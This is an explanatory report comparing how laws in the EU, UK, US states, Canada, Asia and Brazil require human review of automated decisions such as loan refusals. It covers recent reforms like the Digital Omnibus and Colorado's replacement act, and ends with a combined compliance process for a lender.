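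The OECD's nonbinding AI principles, adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024, recommend a capacity for human oversight, a way for people to challenge harmful outputs, and the ability to override or shut down a system that behaves in unwanted ways. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, also nonbinding, allows people to hand over control in limited circumstances but holds that they always remain responsible.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a voluntary standard for how an organisation manages AI. Auditors can certify that a lender has assessed its risks and follows its own procedures. The lender can leave out some of the standard's controls if it explains why. A certificate therefore isn't evidence that an underwriter read a particular applicant's file. It also gives no presumption of conformity under the EU's AI Act.

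### The frameworks side by side

| Framework | Trigger | When a person acts | Standard for the reviewer | Who bears the duty | Main exceptions | Force and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with a legal or similar effect | Afterwards, on request | Real influence on the result, under 2018 guidelines | Organisation that decides, sometimes a credit bureau | Contract, consent or an authorising law lifts the ban | Binding; revision under way |
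| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Afterwards, on request | Authority, training and attention to the facts, under draft guidance | Organisation that decides | Police may withhold safeguards, but a person must then reconsider | Binding since February 2026 |
| EU AI Act | System intended for a listed use | While the system is in use, always | Competence, training, authority | Provider for design, deployer for staffing | Four limited jobs, never with profiling | Binding from December 2027 for listed uses |
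| EU Platform Work Directive | Suspending a worker or causing similar harm | Beforehand, always; again on request | Competence, training, authority, protection from dismissal | Platform | Less harmful decisions need no prior approval | Binding through national law |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Adverse outcome that a system materially influenced | Afterwards, on request | Authority, training, primary evidence, no defaulting | Deployer | Review that is not commercially reasonable; many insurers and health bodies | Starts January 2027; a court order suspends enforcement |
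| California's privacy regulations | Significant decision without human involvement | Afterwards, on request, unless the firm offers an opt-out | Ability to interpret the output, authority to change the result | Business | Some hiring and admission tools; federally regulated financial data | Duties start January 2027 |
| California SB 1120 | Refusing, delaying or changing medical care | Beforehand, always | Qualified clinician who considers the patient's history | Health plan or insurer | Approvals | Binding since January 2025 |
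| Canada's directive | Federal system at impact Level III or IV | Beforehand, always | Training | Department | Levels I and II | Binding on departments |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | High-impact AI in a federal agency | While the system is in use | Training | Agency | Waivers | Issued April 2025; binds agencies |
| Singapore's agent framework | High-stakes or irreversible actions | Beforehand, at checkpoints | No fixed standard | Organisation using the agent | Organisation chooses the checkpoints | Voluntary |
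| Council of Europe convention | Significant effect on human rights | Left to each state | No fixed standard | State | Defence and national security | Treaty; binds states that ratify |
| OECD principles | AI in general | Left open | No fixed standard | Governments and AI organisations | None listed | Not binding |
| UNESCO recommendation | AI in general | Left open | No fixed standard | Member states | None listed | Not binding |
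| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation's own choice | Under its own procedures | Competence, which the organisation defines | Certified organisation | Controls omitted with reasons | Voluntary |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | High-impact AI | While the system is in use | No detailed standard | AI business | Defence and national security | In force since January 2026 |
| South Korea, privacy law | Fully automated decision with a significant effect | Afterwards, on request | No detailed standard | Organisation that decides | Consent, contract or law can bar refusal | In force since March 2024 |
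| Brazil, Article 20 | Solely automated decision | Possibly never; review on request | A machine may review | Organisation that decides | Trade secrets limit explanations | In force |
| Brazil, bill 2338/2023 | High-risk AI | While in use, and on request | Ability to understand and intervene | Developer and deployer | Depends on risk and context | Passed the Senate, December 2024 |
| China, Article 24 | Automated decision with a major effect | No express human review | None | Organisation that decides | Refusal covers only solely automated decisions | In force since November 2021 |
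| Vietnam, AI law | High-risk AI | While the system is in use | Ability to intervene | Provider and deployer | Defence and national security | In force since March 2026 |
| Japan, AI promotion act | None for human review | Left to voluntary guidelines | None | None | Not applicable | In force, without penalties |
| India, data protection act | None for human review | No duty | None | Organisation must keep data accurate | Not applicable | Most duties start in 2027 |

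### What they share

The laws that set a detailed standard for reviewers mostly require them to have authority to change the result, some understanding of the system, and training. Many also require records. A lender that met Colorado's definition of meaningful human review would also meet most of the requirements for reviewers in the other laws.

These requirements are also the easiest to document, since a lender can file a training certificate and a job description for every underwriter. None of the binding laws in the table sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, although the share they catch would be better evidence than these records of whether the electrician's file got a real review.

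### Where they part

Article 22 of the GDPR bans solely automated decisions unless an exception applies, while the UK permits them if the organisation provides safeguards. A loan applicant might not usually notice the difference, because in both places the lender must let her respond and bring in a person if she asks. But if the lender rejects her by a solely automated decision and no exception applies, the rejection is unlawful in the EU even if nobody complains, whereas in the UK it is lawful if the safeguards are in place and the lender meets the general rules on using personal data.

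The laws also differ on whether oversight is an individual right or a product requirement. The AI Act requires providers to build systems that people can oversee, but it does not give a refused applicant the right to have a person review her case. Article 22 of the GDPR gives her that right in some cases but barely regulates software design. EU law combines both approaches, as does South Korean law. Colorado relies mainly on the individual right.

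Reviewing every case protects different people than reviewing only contested ones. Canada's directive, SB 1120 and the Platform Work Directive require human involvement in each serious decision they cover. This helps people who are too ill or busy to appeal, if the reviewer has time to read the file. Review on request reaches fewer people but gives each of them more attention.

The frameworks differ most sharply on whether a person's involvement exempts a decision from the rules. It does under Article 22 and its British and Californian counterparts, but not under the AI Act. In Colorado, it does so only if the system's output no longer materially influences the decision.

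When a framework exempts decisions that involve a human, a firm saves time by adding a reviewer only if the review is token. Properly reviewing every refusal takes far longer than answering the few requests for review the firm would otherwise receive.

### The UK moves to permission

The UK's change applies only to decisions taken since it came into effect in February 2026. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes it as a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

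The UK's approach appeals to lenders because they no longer have to fit each automated decision into one of three exceptions. But it is worse for people who don't use their rights. A ban, if the regulator enforces it, protects even applicants who have never heard of it, while most of the UK's safeguards help only those who read the notice and respond.

### The EU reconsiders Article 22

The European Commission proposed a similar change in November 2025 as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to EU data laws. Under the proposed wording, a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" where one of the existing grounds applies: a contract, an authorising law or explicit consent.

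A rule that permits automated decisions only on three grounds allows the same decisions as a ban with three exceptions. The change in form could still matter in court, because judges usually read exceptions to a right narrowly.

The more practical change concerns contracts. An automated decision can rely on this ground only if it is "necessary" for the contract. An applicant can now argue that it wasn't, because an underwriter could have decided instead. The argument has some force against a lender that employs enough underwriters to assess every decline. The Commission's proposal would defeat it by making the ground available even if a person could have taken the decision. Where several automated methods work equally well, the lender should choose the least intrusive, but it would not have to compare them with human underwriting.

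Member states accepted part of this. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that their first compromise dropped the attempt to weaken Article 22. But the next version included the clarification about contracts. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, describes a text that keeps the prohibition with limited exemptions. The text's preamble states that an automated decision can be "necessary" even if a human could also take it. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the draft that followed in May, contains the same clarification. It also keeps the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision when a lender relies on a contract or consent.

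If that wording becomes law, the electrician will still be able to ask for a person to intervene, but she will find it harder to argue that a person should have made the original decision.

EDRi's *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), written in March about the Commission's proposal, warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. The evidence on hurried reviewers makes the warning about human intervention plausible. The warning about automation becoming the default is harder to judge, because lenders already automate many decisions under the present rule. The EU's data protection authorities were more guarded and wanted clarification so that the changes would be meaningful and legally sound, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*.

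In the same package, the Commission proposed letting organisations reject some requests for personal data made for purposes other than data protection, a change that may matter as much to refused applicants. The applicant in the SCHUFA case and the customer refused a phone contract in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* both used requests for information to find out how a company had assessed them. Under the proposal, a lender might have refused the electrician's request on the ground that she wanted her file to get a loan. The authorities cautioned that such a purpose should not automatically count as abuse, and the Council's drafts require the organisation to show an abusive intention.

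Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027. Negotiations between Parliament and the member states can begin only once it has done so, so Article 22 still applies in its original form.

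White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that Ireland, which chaired the talks, defends the package as a way to cut compliance costs and encourage innovation. Some supporters of reform are disappointed. Truth on the Market complained in June, in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), that the Council seemed likely to deliver less than the Commission had proposed.

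### Later and lighter duties under the AI Act

The regulation that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties also softened the Act's general duty on "AI literacy", the knowledge staff need to use AI sensibly. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had enough of it, but now they must only take measures to support its development. The regulation's preamble cites the burden on smaller companies. The duty to assign trained, competent people to oversee high-risk systems is separate, so a lender can't use the softer wording to justify assigning an untrained underwriter to oversee one.

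Naranjo and Day argue in *Digital Omnibus Moves Forward, Trampling Fundamental Rights* that the agreement significantly weakens several safeguards. But one amendment could help overseers by now letting deployers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and only where strictly necessary. A lender could use such data to check whether its credit score disadvantages an ethnic group.

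### Colorado drops impact assessments

Colorado's 2024 act would have required companies to look for problems before anyone complained. Its replacement removed the requirements for risk management programmes and impact assessments, and the duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination (Morrison Foerster, 2026). It replaced them with notices and limited rights after an adverse outcome.

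Industry argued that Colorado's older act would be expensive. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, many in the technology industry also warned that companies would avoid doing business in the state. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) objects that the new act removes important testing requirements, exempts many organisations likely to use these systems, and gives individuals no right to sue under it.

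Impact assessments and individual reviews find different errors, which makes the trade-off worse than it first appears. An assessment might have shown that the bureau's name-matching failed unusually often for people with common surnames, whereas a review finds the mistake only in the file of someone who requests one. But a written assessment wouldn't have corrected the electrician's refusal, and the new act gives her a way to seek that correction. The act also remains broader than California's regulations, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes.

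Existing discrimination law still applies to Colorado's developers and deployers. If an automated decision breaks that law, courts are to divide liability according to each company's share of the fault. Neither company can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other.

### Federal pressure on the states

Colorado's legislature also faced pressure from Washington. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Supporters of blocking state laws argue that companies can't reasonably follow fifty different sets of rules. Opponents reply that Congress has passed nothing comparable, so blocking the state laws would leave people with less protection.

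According to EPIC, 40 state attorneys general, including Colorado's, opposed the moratorium. Governor Polis supported it. xAI claims in its lawsuit that the 2024 act violated free speech and equal protection. EPIC thought in May that the act's replacement might make some or all of those claims moot, but the court's order remains in place.

The UK, the EU and Colorado have all moved towards fewer duties before a decision and more reliance on remedies afterwards. But the EU's Platform Work Directive requires a person to approve suspensions, California requires the same for refusals of medical care, and South Korea and Vietnam have introduced new supervision duties.

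### Three proposals from November 2026

Three international initiatives in November 2026 used the language of control and oversight, mainly about AI as a whole. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Prime Minister Andy Burnham was mainly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction, which is a different problem from an automated system wrongly refusing someone a loan.

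The six countries and ten companies that signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the agreement sets no deadlines or common risk limits. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Such oversight would mean an institution watching over AI companies or governments, and it could exist without a person reviewing individual automated decisions, such as those on underwriting applications.

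### Military and national security uses

Many of these frameworks exempt military or national security uses, where a mistake could do the most harm. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe convention excludes national defence and doesn't require states to apply it to activities that protect national security. South Korea and Vietnam have similar exclusions, and M-25-21 does not cover national security systems.

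Governments defend these exclusions by citing secrecy and other bodies of law, such as the law of armed conflict. The argument is stronger for a weapon than for a security service's assessment of a job applicant. The UK is unusual in applying some rules on automated decisions to its intelligence services, though these rules are looser.

### One process for four jurisdictions

If the lender operates in the EU, the UK, Colorado and California and wants to treat every refused applicant the same way, it could apply the strictest rule at each step.

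| Step | Common rule | Where the strictest version comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Before the application | Tell people clearly that a system will help to decide | Colorado and California |
| Refusal letter | Explain the system's role and the facts that counted most, and how to get the data sources, correct errors and request review | Colorado for the contents, the EU for the explanation |
| After a request | Confirm within 10 days and answer within a month | Colorado for the confirmation, the GDPR for the answer |
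| Review | A trained person with authority hears the applicant and examines primary evidence | Colorado for the evidence, the EU and UK for the hearing |
| Records | Keep proof of the review for at least three years | Colorado |
| Suspected fault | Suspend the affected use and notify the provider and the authority | EU AI Act, from December 2027 |

This would work for the electrician in all four places. The Colorado General Assembly's rules let the lender post the first notice publicly, for example beside the application form. If California's rules apply to the lender's data, it could offer Californians an appeal instead of building a separate opt-out.

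Of the four frameworks, only the EU's requires the lender to show that a contract, consent or a specific law permits an ordinary automated decline. The lender might avoid this requirement by having underwriters properly review every EU decline before it goes out, but that would need far more staff than reviewing declines only on request. If it did the same in Colorado, applicants could still ask for another review unless the lender proved that the score had not materially influenced the decision.

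The lender could apply Colorado's ban on AI assistance during reviews everywhere, but that would probably be unwise. It could deprive a British reviewer of software that spots conflicting dates of birth. The lender would do better to switch such tools off only for Colorado cases.

The lender also needs to set retention periods for its records by jurisdiction. Colorado requires it to keep them for at least three years, while the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. The lender may have a good reason to keep European files for three years, such as defending a legal claim, but Colorado's rule alone doesn't justify it.

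The frameworks differ most in the paperwork they require. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a deployer must assess a credit-scoring system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, under Article 27. California requires its own risk assessment, and Colorado has dropped the requirement. Lenders in the EU must report serious incidents to the system's provider and the market surveillance authority, while lenders elsewhere answer to different regulators.

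The complaint about conflicting rules has some basis, mostly in the requirements for assessments, legal grounds and reports. None of the four laws prohibits the lender from giving every refused applicant a trained reviewer who reads the evidence and can change the decision.
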